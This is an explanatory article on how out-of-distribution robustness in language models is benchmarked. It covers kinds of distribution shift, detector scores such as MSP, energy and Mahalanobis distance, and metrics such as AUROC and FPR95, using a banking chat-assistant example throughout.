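# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution robustness in language models

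## What out-of-distribution means for a language model

Developers train a language model on one body of text, and people then use it on others. In statistics, a distribution is, loosely, the source that produces the data. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data. A benchmark (a public test with a fixed way of scoring) has to specify how they differ, because nearly every new sentence differs from the training data somehow.

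Suppose a bank's developers collected a few thousand customer messages for a chat assistant and labelled each one with an intent, the action the customer wants, such as checking a balance, freezing a card or disputing a charge. They then trained a model to sort messages into those intents. A new message that reads "how much is in my savings account?" is in-distribution (ID). "Do I need a visa for Kenya?" is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it matches no intent on the list, so it belongs to a new class. "yo am i skint or what" is OOD only in style, because the customer wants a balance but no training message used that slang. The assistant should decline the visa question and answer the slang one.

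Most benchmarks measure unfamiliarity against the smaller, task-specific data, not against everything the model ever processed. Either message can therefore count as unfamiliar even though a large language model's original training text contains plenty of visa advice and slang. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) opens with a similar example, in which a dialogue system with a finite list of intents meets an endless variety of requests. Sometimes there is no task-specific training at all. For *Beyond the Known* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT a prompt with the supported intents and a few examples of each, and asked it to return either a matching intent or the word "unknown". Only the list in the prompt defined what was in-distribution.

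### Detection and generalisation

Benchmarks measure two abilities. OOD detection is deciding whether an input is unlike the training data, so that the system can decline or ask for help. OOD generalisation is answering such inputs correctly. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) presents these as the two main routes to a reliable system, and they have different mathematical targets. For generalisation, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training with the one at test time. When the two differ, the goal is to find the model with the lowest expected loss on the test distribution. For detection, Lang and colleagues add a class. If a bank's assistant supports K intents, the test data contain K + 1, and every unsupported request belongs to the extra class. The detector can therefore put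 a visa question in that class without identifying its topic.

A system can have either ability without the other. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, further trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then ran it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy was 93.8% on the film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp, so the change of subject did not reduce accuracy. But when they used the classifier's confidence to tell the two sets apart, the AUROC was only 57.5%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input; guessing gives 50%.) The classifier was also confident about the Yelp reviews, so its confidence did little to distinguish them from the film reviews.

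The same study contains the opposite case. A RoBERTa classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scored 90.1% on its in-distribution data set, SNLI, and 67.5% on another, RTE. A separate language model, GPT-2, used as the detector, nonetheless distinguished the RTE inputs from the SNLI ones with an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 78.7% for the classifier's own confidence score. GPT-2 also distinguished film reviews from Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, so the poor detection in the Yelp case was due to the confidence score rather than to similarity between the data sets.

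Training a model to detect out-of-distribution inputs can make it generalise less well. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) compares a range of detection methods with the simplest baseline, and all except the method it proposes lost some ability to generalise. The proposed method measures uncertainty about new classes separately from uncertainty about changes that leave the classes the same.

Researchers also disagree about whether an input like the slang message should test detection or generalisation. Most of the literature takes "out-of-distribution" to mean new classes, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), while some authors want detectors to flag changes of style as well, because such changes can lower accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) favours generalisation for mild changes, because a model that learned handwritten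 digits would often do better to adapt to typed ones than to flag them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that some changes leave the list of labels intact but still make the input unanswerable. For the bank, an example would be a voice message so garbled that no clerk could tell what the customer wanted. Both positions seem right about their own cases. A benchmark that rewards a detector for rejecting slang therefore rewards the wrong behaviour for this bank.

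### Kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the training data and the data that the system later meets. Six kinds recur in work on text.

- Background shift is a change in features that do not determine the label, such as topic, genre or style. The slang message is one. Arora and colleagues give the example of film reviews and book reviews, where the words of praise stay the same and "movie" becomes "book". Papers on images usually call this covariate shift.
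- Semantic shift is a change in the features that do determine the label, typically because classes arrive that were absent from training. The visa question is one, and so is a request for meal vouchers to a system that books flights.
- Task shift means that the input belongs to a different job altogether, as when a topic classifier receives a pair of sentences meant for inference. Arora and colleagues left it out of their study on the ground that users generally know what a system is for. That was reasonable for the classifiers of 2021 and is less obviously so for an open chat box.
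- Temporal shift comes from the passage of time. Lang and colleagues point out that a language model's knowledge stops at a cut-off date and that new tasks can appear afterwards. For the bank it might be new slang (a change of background) or a new kind of account (a new class).
- Adversarial shift is deliberate: somebody alters an input to make the system fail. Researchers have traditionally studied it apart from the other kinds, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) recounts, though the two problems meet when an attacker disguises an unsupported request so that a detector will accept it.
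- The reversal of a spurious correlation is the least visible. A spurious correlation is a clue that goes with the label in training without being a reason for it. Suppose every fraud report in the bank's data happened to contain the word "urgent", and customers later began to write "urgent" about their balances. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, use the name correlation shift for cases where such clues change or reverse at test time. In text the standard example is HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words although one does not follow from the other. A model that learned to treat shared words as a sign of inference will be wrong about them, and confident.

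Real inputs often show several of these kinds of shift at once. Arora and colleagues classify each of their data sets by the most prominent one. Yu and colleagues note that a model cannot generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that even solvable shifts are hard to handle all together.

Papers also call OOD inputs near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. If the bank offers no mortgages, a mortgage question is near OOD for its assistant and a request for a soup recipe is far OOD. But papers define the two terms differently. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) defines them by meaning, so related subjects are near and unrelated ones are far. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used image benchmark, counts a data set as near when only the classes are new, and as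 far when the style has obviously changed too. So the "near OOD" scores of two papers may not reflect the same difficulty.

The distinction between near and far OOD still matters a good deal for language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports tests of Meta's LLaMA models without further training. Detectors that measured distance in the models' internal representations were almost perfect on far OOD text and notably worse on two near OOD sets, one of banking requests and one of travel requests. Larger models did better on the near sets, with a jump at 65 billion parameters. These models are old now, but the gap is a reason to check whether an impressive detection figure comes from near or far OOD inputs.

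### How a detector works

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean "more familiar", the system accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to set the threshold, which is to accept a high share of ID data, typically 95%. The bank could score 1,000 ordinary messages that it had kept out of training and put the threshold just above the 50 lowest scores. The bank needs no OOD examples for this, which helps because it cannot know in advance what customers will type.

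Detectors differ mainly in the score, and five scores turn up again and again.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's probability for its top class:

MSP(x) = max over classes k of p(y = k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class, as a baseline for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They warned against reading it as real confidence, since a digit classifier given random noise assigned its predicted class a probability of 91%. They argued that it can still be used for detection because out-of-distribution inputs tend to get lower values than correctly classified in-distribution inputs, and a detector only needs the ranking.

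The energy score uses the raw outputs, or logits, from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −τ · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/τ)

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and τ, the temperature, is 1 in the simplest case. Lower energy means more familiar. The difference from MSP shows in a small invented example. Let the assistant's three intents get logits of 8, 2 and 1 for one message and 3, −3 and −4 for another. The gaps between the logits are identical, so MSP is 0.997 both times. The energies are about −8 and −3. Converting logits to probabilities throws away their overall level, and if unfamiliar inputs produce low logits across the board, that level is the useful part. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images with MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy is still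 a standard score, though *TriScore* (2026) identifies a weakness: some classes get larger logits as a matter of course, whatever the input, and this bias leaks into the energy.

Perplexity needs a language model and no labels. It expresses how surprising a text is to that model, per token (a word or piece of a word):

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens, and each term is the log-probability of a token given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Dividing by T adjusts for length, because a text's probability falls as it gets longer. Higher perplexity means the text is less familiar to the model, but Arora and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their formula, so in their paper a higher score means more familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*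 raises a deeper objection, that the probability of an input is a different quantity from the probability that the input is OOD. For example, a genuine but oddly worded question about a card can be very improbable text without being OOD.

The last two scores measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs internally. For the Mahalanobis distance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score for an input with embedding f(x) is

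M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

In words, it is the squared distance to the closest class mean, with a minus sign, in units that allow for how widely the training data spread in each direction. The formula treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on real embeddings, found that it failed, and proposed the nearest-neighbour distance, which makes no assumption about shape. It scales every embedding to length 1 and takes the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training example:

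r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Their results on an image classifier show that averages can hide large differences between data sets. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted an average of 29% of OOD images across five data sets, and the Mahalanobis detector 38%. Yet the Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five. It wrongly accepted 9% of photographed house numbers and 84% of photographed scenes.

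*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single score does well across all regimes. It also proves that, under mild conditions, quite different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no threshold will separate them. The experiments used images and tables, but the proof does not depend on the kind of data. The visa question and the slang message may therefore get the same score, and the bank cannot tell from the score alone which one to answer.

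### Kinds of evidence

Lang and colleagues sort OOD test sets for text by where the OOD inputs come from: people label or write them, researchers hold out some classes of an existing data set, or researchers take them from a different data set. Theory, accuracy tests and generated tests provide other kinds of evidence. The conclusions a result can support depend on what the researchers held fixed.

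| Kind of evidence | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and simulation | One kind of shift at a time | The true distributions, which the researchers know exactly |
| Hidden classes | Which classes the model saw in training | The source and style of the text |
| Purpose-written queries | Whether a request matches any intent | The list of supported intents |
| Pairs of data sets | Everything that differs between the two sets | The trained model |
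| Cross-domain accuracy suites | The domain of the text | The task and its labels |
| Generated tests | The individual test items | The procedure that produces them |
| Tests of safety classifiers | The source or form of the prompts | The decision between safe and unsafe |
| Comparisons across benchmarks | The benchmark | The models or detectors |

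## How AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall work

Most studies of OOD detection sum up a detector in one or two numbers, usually AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It suits OOD detection because it does not depend on the threshold developers choose. Plain accuracy would mislead when few inputs are OOD. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 messages are OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC partly for this reason in the 2016 paper that coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

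### The curve and the area under it

A higher score here means a more familiar input, and the system accepts inputs that score above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted (vertical axis) against the share of OOD inputs accepted (horizontal axis) for every threshold. At a very high threshold the system accepts nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs to the top right, where the system accepts everything. A good detector's curve rises steeply because the detector accepts most ID inputs before it accepts many OOD ones. Random guessing produces the diagonal, and the area under it is 50%.

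Suppose four ID messages score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and three OOD messages score 5, 2 and 1. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by a quarter for each ID message and right by a third for each OOD message. When the threshold reaches the OOD message that scores 5, three of the four ID messages are already above it, so the strip under that step has a height of 3/4. The strips for the other two OOD messages have a height of 1. The area under the curve is the average of the three heights, 11/12 or about 92%.

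Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 12 ways to pair an ID message with an OOD one, and the ID message scores higher in 11 of them. In general,

AUROC = P(S_ID > S_OOD) + ½ · P(S_ID = S_OOD)

where S_ID and S_OOD are the scores of a random ID input and a random OOD input, and ties count half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change AUROC, which allows a fair comparison between MSP, which lies between 0 and 1, and the energy score, which has no bounds. A paper can also treat either class as "positive" without changing AUROC, as long as it flips the sign of the score to match, because the chance that an ID input looks more familiar than an OOD input is the same as the chance that the OOD input looks less familiar than the ID input.

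A sign error in the score turns an AUROC of 92% into 8%. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) state that higher scores mean "more likely OOD" but print the Mahalanobis distance with a minus sign, which would rank the most distant texts as the most familiar. Their near-perfect results suggest that only the printed formula is wrong. An AUROC below 50% can also occur without a sign error. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues report an AUROC of 45.1% for a classifier that tended to be more confident about OOD inputs than about ID data.

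### What happens at one threshold

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. FAR95 is the share of ID inputs that the system rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better for both, and random guessing gives 95%, not 50%.

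An idealised detector shows how these figures relate to AUROC. Call it detector A, and let its scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean d for ID inputs and mean 0 for OOD inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is then normal too, with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

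AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For FPR95, 95% of the ID scores lie above d − 1.645, so that is the threshold. The share of OOD scores above it is

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

| Distance d between the means | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

With d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92, which most papers print as 92%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which 90% or more is "excellent". At the usual threshold, however, the detector accepts 36% of OOD inputs, so more than a third of the bank's unsupported requests would reach the intent classifier, which would assign each one an intent.

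The table holds only for score distributions of this shape, and real distributions can be very different. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports results for plain MSP as a baseline for its own detector, ODIN, using a classifier trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Against cropped photographs from another collection, MSP had an AUROC of 82.0% and an FPR95 of 66.6%. Against images of random noise, its AUROC was slightly better, at 84.3%, but its FPR95 was 99.2%, which is worse than the 95% expected from guessing.

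This probably happened because the noise images all received nearly the same score. If that score was lower than about 84% of the ID scores but above the lowest 5%, almost every noise image would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. A somewhat stricter threshold would then have rejected nearly all of them. AUROC reflects performance at that stricter threshold, but FPR95 does not.

### Two quantities under one name

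For detector A, FPR95 and FAR95 are equal because its two score distributions have the same shape. The two rates diverge when the shapes differ. Suppose detector B's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID inputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on OOD inputs. The wider OOD spread is plausible for a banking chat assistant, because its ID messages are all about banking while OOD messages could be about anything.

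Detector B has an AUROC of Φ(3/√5), or 91%, whichever class is positive. To accept 95% of ID inputs, it needs a threshold of 3 − 1.645 = 1.355, at which it also accepts 25% of OOD inputs (its FPR95). To catch 95% of OOD inputs, it needs a threshold of 2 × 1.645 = 3.29. This is above the average ID score, so the detector rejects 61% of ID inputs (its FAR95).

Papers use the two names inconsistently because the meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is positive. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of positives that the detector labels as positive, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it labels as positive. Liang and colleagues made ID the positive class, so their false positives are OOD inputs that the detector labels as ID. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a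 detector on miscellaneous outliers and made OOD the positive class, so their "FPR95" is the share of ID inputs that the detector labels as OOD.

Papers on text use both conventions. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues kept the false-alarm meaning but gave it a clearer name, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, or FAR95. Arora and colleagues followed them. In their survey, Lang and colleagues say that ID inputs are usually the positive class, and they define the rate as Liang and colleagues did. The same convention appears in two papers on detection methods, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021), and more recently in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

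| Paper | Positive class | Name in the paper | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Each in turn | None; AUROC and AUPR only | Nothing at a fixed threshold |
| Liang and colleagues (ODIN) | ID | FPR at 95% TPR | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95) |
| *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* | ID | FPR at 95% TPR | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95) |
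| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (outlier exposure) | OOD | FPR95; FPR90 for text | ID inputs rejected (FAR95; FAR90 for text) |
| Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues | OOD | FAR95 | ID inputs rejected (FAR95) |
| *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* | OOD | FAR95 | ID inputs rejected (FAR95) |
| *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* | ID | FPR95 | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95) |
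| Lang and colleagues (survey) | Usually ID | FPR@N | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95 when N = 95) |
| *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* | ID | FPR@TPR95 | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95) |

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that the image benchmark OpenOOD and the paper that introduced the ViM detector use the name FPR@95 for different quantities, and that some papers don't specify which class is positive. A reader who copies numbers from several papers into one table may therefore be comparing the rate of accepted OOD inputs with the rate of rejected ID inputs.

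The false-positive rate also depends on the chosen recall level. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used 95% for images and 90% for text. For detector A with d = 2, lowering the recall level from 95% to 90% reduces the false-positive rate from 36% to 24%.

Papers also define "detection error" in two ways. Liang and colleagues average the two error rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, while *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* uses the lowest average across all thresholds. Detector A scores 20.6% under the first definition and 15.9% under the second.

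### When OOD inputs are rare

None of these figures depends on how common OOD inputs are. This is convenient for a benchmark and awkward for a bank, whose staff want to know how many of the rejected messages really were out-of-distribution. That share is the precision. If π is the proportion of OOD inputs in the traffic, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of ID inputs that it rejects, then

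precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 100 of 10,000 messages are OOD, detector A with d = 2 catches 95 of them at the threshold for 95% recall. It also rejects 36% of the 9,900 ordinary messages, or about 3,577. Its precision is 95/3,672, or about 2.6%, so the system turns away about 38 customers with ordinary requests for every unsupported request it stops.

Benchmarks tend to contain far more OOD inputs than that. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* used equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, and at that ratio the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 72%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one OOD example for every five ID ones, which would lower the precision to 34% but leave the AUROC at 92%.

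Even a very high AUROC may not be enough when OOD messages are rare. With 1% of the traffic OOD and d = 4, the AUROC is 99.8%, but at 95% recall only about half of the rejected messages are OOD. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant does when it rejects a message. Many false alarms are tolerable if it only asks "did you mean your savings account?", but they are expensive if it hands the customer to a human agent.

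### Sampling error and the choice of threshold

FPR95 is estimated from a finite number of inputs, and the estimate has two sources of error. Suppose researchers test detector A, with d = 2, on 100 ID and 100 OOD messages. The OOD sample alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on roughly the five lowest ID scores, and by standard large-sample formulas this contributes a standard error of about 7.9 points. Together, the two sources give a 95% margin of about 18 points either side of the true FPR95 of 36%. The margin for AUROC on the same data is under 4 points.

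Much of that gap is a difference in scale, since FPR95 changes about 3.6 times as fast as AUROC for a given change in d. After correction for this, FPR95 is still about 40% noisier. With 1,000 messages of each kind, the margins shrink to about 6 points for FPR95 and 1 point for AUROC, so a 3-point difference in FPR95 between two detectors would need a careful test. The usual test is to resample the inputs many times and recompute the difference each time, with both detectors scoring the same inputs. Averaging over ten training runs, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did, reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from a small test set.

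FAR95 has a second problem, which larger samples do not fix. Setting its threshold requires a sample of OOD inputs, and the threshold changes with that sample, whereas the threshold for FPR95 needs only ID data. The threshold that catches 95% of soup recipes will probably catch far fewer mortgage questions. So the bank could not know in advance which threshold gives 95% recall, unless its OOD sample happens to resemble what customers later type.

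Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this kind of tailoring in general, and they measured what happens without it. They set the threshold of an ODIN detector for small photographs of ten kinds of object so that it accepted 95% of ID images. The detector then missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD collection, TinyImageNet, and 50.9% of those in another, a set of photographed house numbers. When they used a third OOD collection to help choose the threshold, the detector missed 17.0% of the house numbers but rejected 19.6% of ID images. A results table can hide this trade-off if it uses the best threshold for each OOD collection instead of one global threshold.

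A detector can also be tuned to a particular OOD data set before the threshold is set. For each OOD data set, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to pick, from 210 combinations, the ODIN settings with the lowest FPR95. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich nonetheless declined to compare their results directly with the ODIN results, because their experiments kept the OOD test data unknown, as it would be in use.

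### What other measures add

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on prevalence. AUPR-Out treats OOD inputs as the positive class and AUPR-In treats ID inputs as the positive class, and the two can differ greatly for the same detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on film reviews and used product reviews as OOD inputs. The AUROC was 95%, AUPR-In was 99% and AUPR-Out was 60%. With a different set of film reviews as OOD inputs, the AUROC was almost the same at 94%, but AUPR-Out was 80%. Much of that increase is probably due to prevalence, since OOD reviews made up about 11% of the first test and 28% of the second.

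Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs, the same paper reports an AUPR-In of 88%, but guessing would give 86%. The AUROC of 61% is a better indication of performance, since guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

AUPR can also rank detectors differently from the other measures, since it gives a good deal of weight to the inputs a detector flags first. In one of the image tests by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, a detector with a separate confidence output beat MSP on AUROC (86.9% against 84.4%) and FAR95 (38.7% against 49.3%), but had a lower AUPR (48.6% against 51.9%).

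Two further measures concentrate on the part of the ROC curve that a system might use. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches when it may reject only 1% of ID inputs. Partial AUROC is the area under a chosen stretch of the curve. One can express it as the average recall while the share of rejected ID inputs stays below a limit, such as 10%. Applied to detector A with d = 2 and to detector B, they give a very different picture from AUROC:

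| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92% | 91% |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 36% | 25% |
| FAR95 (lower is better) | 36% | 61% |
| Recall of OOD inputs with 1% of ID inputs rejected | 37% | 63% |
| Average recall with up to 10% of ID inputs rejected | 59% | 73% |

The two ROC curves cross where both detectors reject 16% of ID inputs and catch 84% of OOD ones. Detector B is better for a bank that can turn away very few genuine customers, despite its slightly lower AUROC, while detector A is better for a system that must stop nearly every OOD input. Rankings also change with the metric in published comparisons. Among the ODIN detectors tested in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), a different network was best on each of AUROC, AUPR and FPR95. Measuring performance at very low rejection rates requires a lot of data, because with 100 ID messages, the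 threshold for a 1% rejection rate depends on about one score.

Risk-coverage curves plot risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of inputs it answers. They are the natural way to score selective prediction, which Lang and colleagues describe as giving higher-quality answers by abstaining on uncertain inputs. The curves count wrong answers to ID inputs, which AUROC for OOD detection ignores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) separates detecting outliers from detecting misclassified inputs, using the same AUROC formula for both and changing only the label.

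The difference can be large. Suppose the bank's classifier gets 5% of ordinary messages wrong, whatever their familiarity score, and 1% of the traffic is OOD. If the assistant answers everything, about 6.0% of its answers are wrong. With detector A, d = 2 and the usual threshold, coverage falls to 94% and risk falls only to 5.4%, because most of the errors were on ordinary messages all along. A detector whose score also picked out the classifier's own mistakes could do much better on this measure with the same AUROC. (Studies of intent detection often add the F1 score on unknown intents, which combines precision and recall at the threshold actually in use.)

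### The dispute over AUROC

The oldest criticism of AUROC concerns prevalence. Hendrycks and Gimpel called AUROC "not ideal" when one class is much more common than the other and reported AUPR beside it. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead in that case, and Lang and colleagues call it biased. "Biased" seems the wrong word, because the expected value of AUROC is the same at any prevalence. But readers take a high AUROC to mean that few rejections will be mistaken, which it doesn't measure. *SG-OIF* (2025), a paper on finding mislabelled images, counts AUROC's insensitivity to prevalence as an advantage over AUPR, which it is when comparing results across test sets with different class proportions.

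A stronger complaint is that AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use. An assistant that rejects 80% of its customers' ordinary messages is useless, yet its performance at that threshold counts towards AUROC. This averaging can hide important differences between detectors, as it does with A and B. FPR95 avoids this problem but relies on one arbitrary threshold, as *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) notes in a study of arc welding.

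Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add a complaint about separation. AUROC is 100% whenever every OOD input scores on the right side of every ID input, whether the gap between them is wide or tiny. With a tiny gap, a small error in the threshold ruins the result. They simulated nine detectors in three groups with nearly identical AUROCs and showed that the members of a group could differ greatly in how sharply performance changed with the threshold. To capture this they proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher meaning "more likely OOD". One curve plots the share of ID inputs rejected at each threshold and another the share of OOD inputs missed, and

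AUTC = (area under the first curve + area under the second curve) / 2

Zero is perfect, and 0.5 is what a detector gets when it cannot separate the classes at all.

The worry about thresholds is sound, but AUTC is a questionable answer to it. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the rejection curve is simply the average score of ID inputs, and the area under the other curve is 1 minus the average score of OOD inputs. So

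AUTC = ½ · (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)

and the measure depends on nothing but the gap between two averages. Let every ID input score 0.4 and every OOD input 0.6. The AUTC is 0.4. Stretch the scale so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1, and the AUTC is a perfect 0, although the detector can make exactly the same decisions as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity to rescaling among the limits of AUTC, together with the equal weight it gives to both kinds of error and its conflict with scores that are meant to be honest probabilities.

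In one of their own results, AUROC was a better guide than AUTC. On TinyImageNet, the detector SNGP scored better than ODIN on AUTC (26.4% against 33.6%, where lower is better) but worse on AUROC (97.4% against 99.1%). At the threshold set from ID data, ODIN missed 4.3% of the OOD images and SNGP missed 14.1%. The researchers leave to future work whether wide separation leads to more reliable detection on new data.

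Much of the case for keeping AUROC follows from its definition as a ranking probability. It needs no threshold, so it doesn't commit the reader to one application's trade-off between types of error. Its value is the same whichever class a paper calls positive, which avoids the confusion around FPR95, and it is less noisy on small test sets. It also allows comparison with a decade of earlier work, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no OOD detection paper that omitted it. The measures often agree in practice, and Arora and colleagues found similar trends for AUROC and FAR95 across their pairs of text data sets.

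AUROC is also useful for diagnosis. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses it to criticize existing detectors. The paper trains a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD inputs by the features of an image network, and gives it labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. It treats the gap between the classifier's AUROC and 100% as error that no detector using those features could remove. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might have separated more of the inputs, but results at a single threshold would not have shown how much information the features contained.

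Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend that researchers report both error rates at a fixed threshold alongside any area measure, such as AUROC. They also recommend setting that threshold from ID data or a separate OOD validation set and using it for every OOD test set. With these results, a bank can put its own share of unsupported requests into the precision formula and calculate how many customers the detector would turn away.

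## Why the kind of shift decides which detector works

Developers usually have to choose a detector before they have any OOD inputs to test it on, so they have to guess how those inputs will differ from the training data. MSP works better for one kind of difference and perplexity for another. Arora and colleagues derived this result from a simple model of text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, illustrated it with a simulation and tested it on real data.

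### Semantic and background features

The model splits a text x into semantic features s, whose distribution depends on the label, and background features b, whose distribution does not. For the bank's intent classifier, the word "balance" would belong to s and slang to b. The two parts are independent, so the probability of the text is

p(x) = p(s) · p(b)

where p is the true distribution of the training data, not a model's estimate of it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label y:

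p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

= p(s | y) · p(b | y) · p(y)

∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

The sign ∝ means "equal apart from a factor that is the same for every label". We can drop p(b | y) because we assume it equals p(b) for every label, so it cancels when we scale the label probabilities to add up to 1.

An ideal classifier would therefore return the same probabilities, and so the same MSP, for "yo am i skint or what" as for the same request in standard English. The slang would lower p(x), because p(x) still contains p(b). But p(x) also varies with harmless differences in background, and this variation can hide a change in s.

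The derivation's middle line holds only if s and b are independent within each label, but the paper assumes only that they are independent overall, which doesn't guarantee this. The derivation also describes an ideal classifier, whereas a real one may have learned to use a background feature that happened to correlate with a label in its training data. Whether a word is background or semantic also depends on the task. For example, "movie" is background when the labels are positive and negative, but semantic when the labels are kinds of product.

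### A simulation with 200 features

The simulation has no estimation error because the researchers specified the distributions themselves. Each input is a list of 200 numbers, some semantic and the rest background, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The semantic numbers have a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, the background numbers have a mean of 0 in both, and every number has a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier adds up the semantic numbers and gives the background numbers zero weight.

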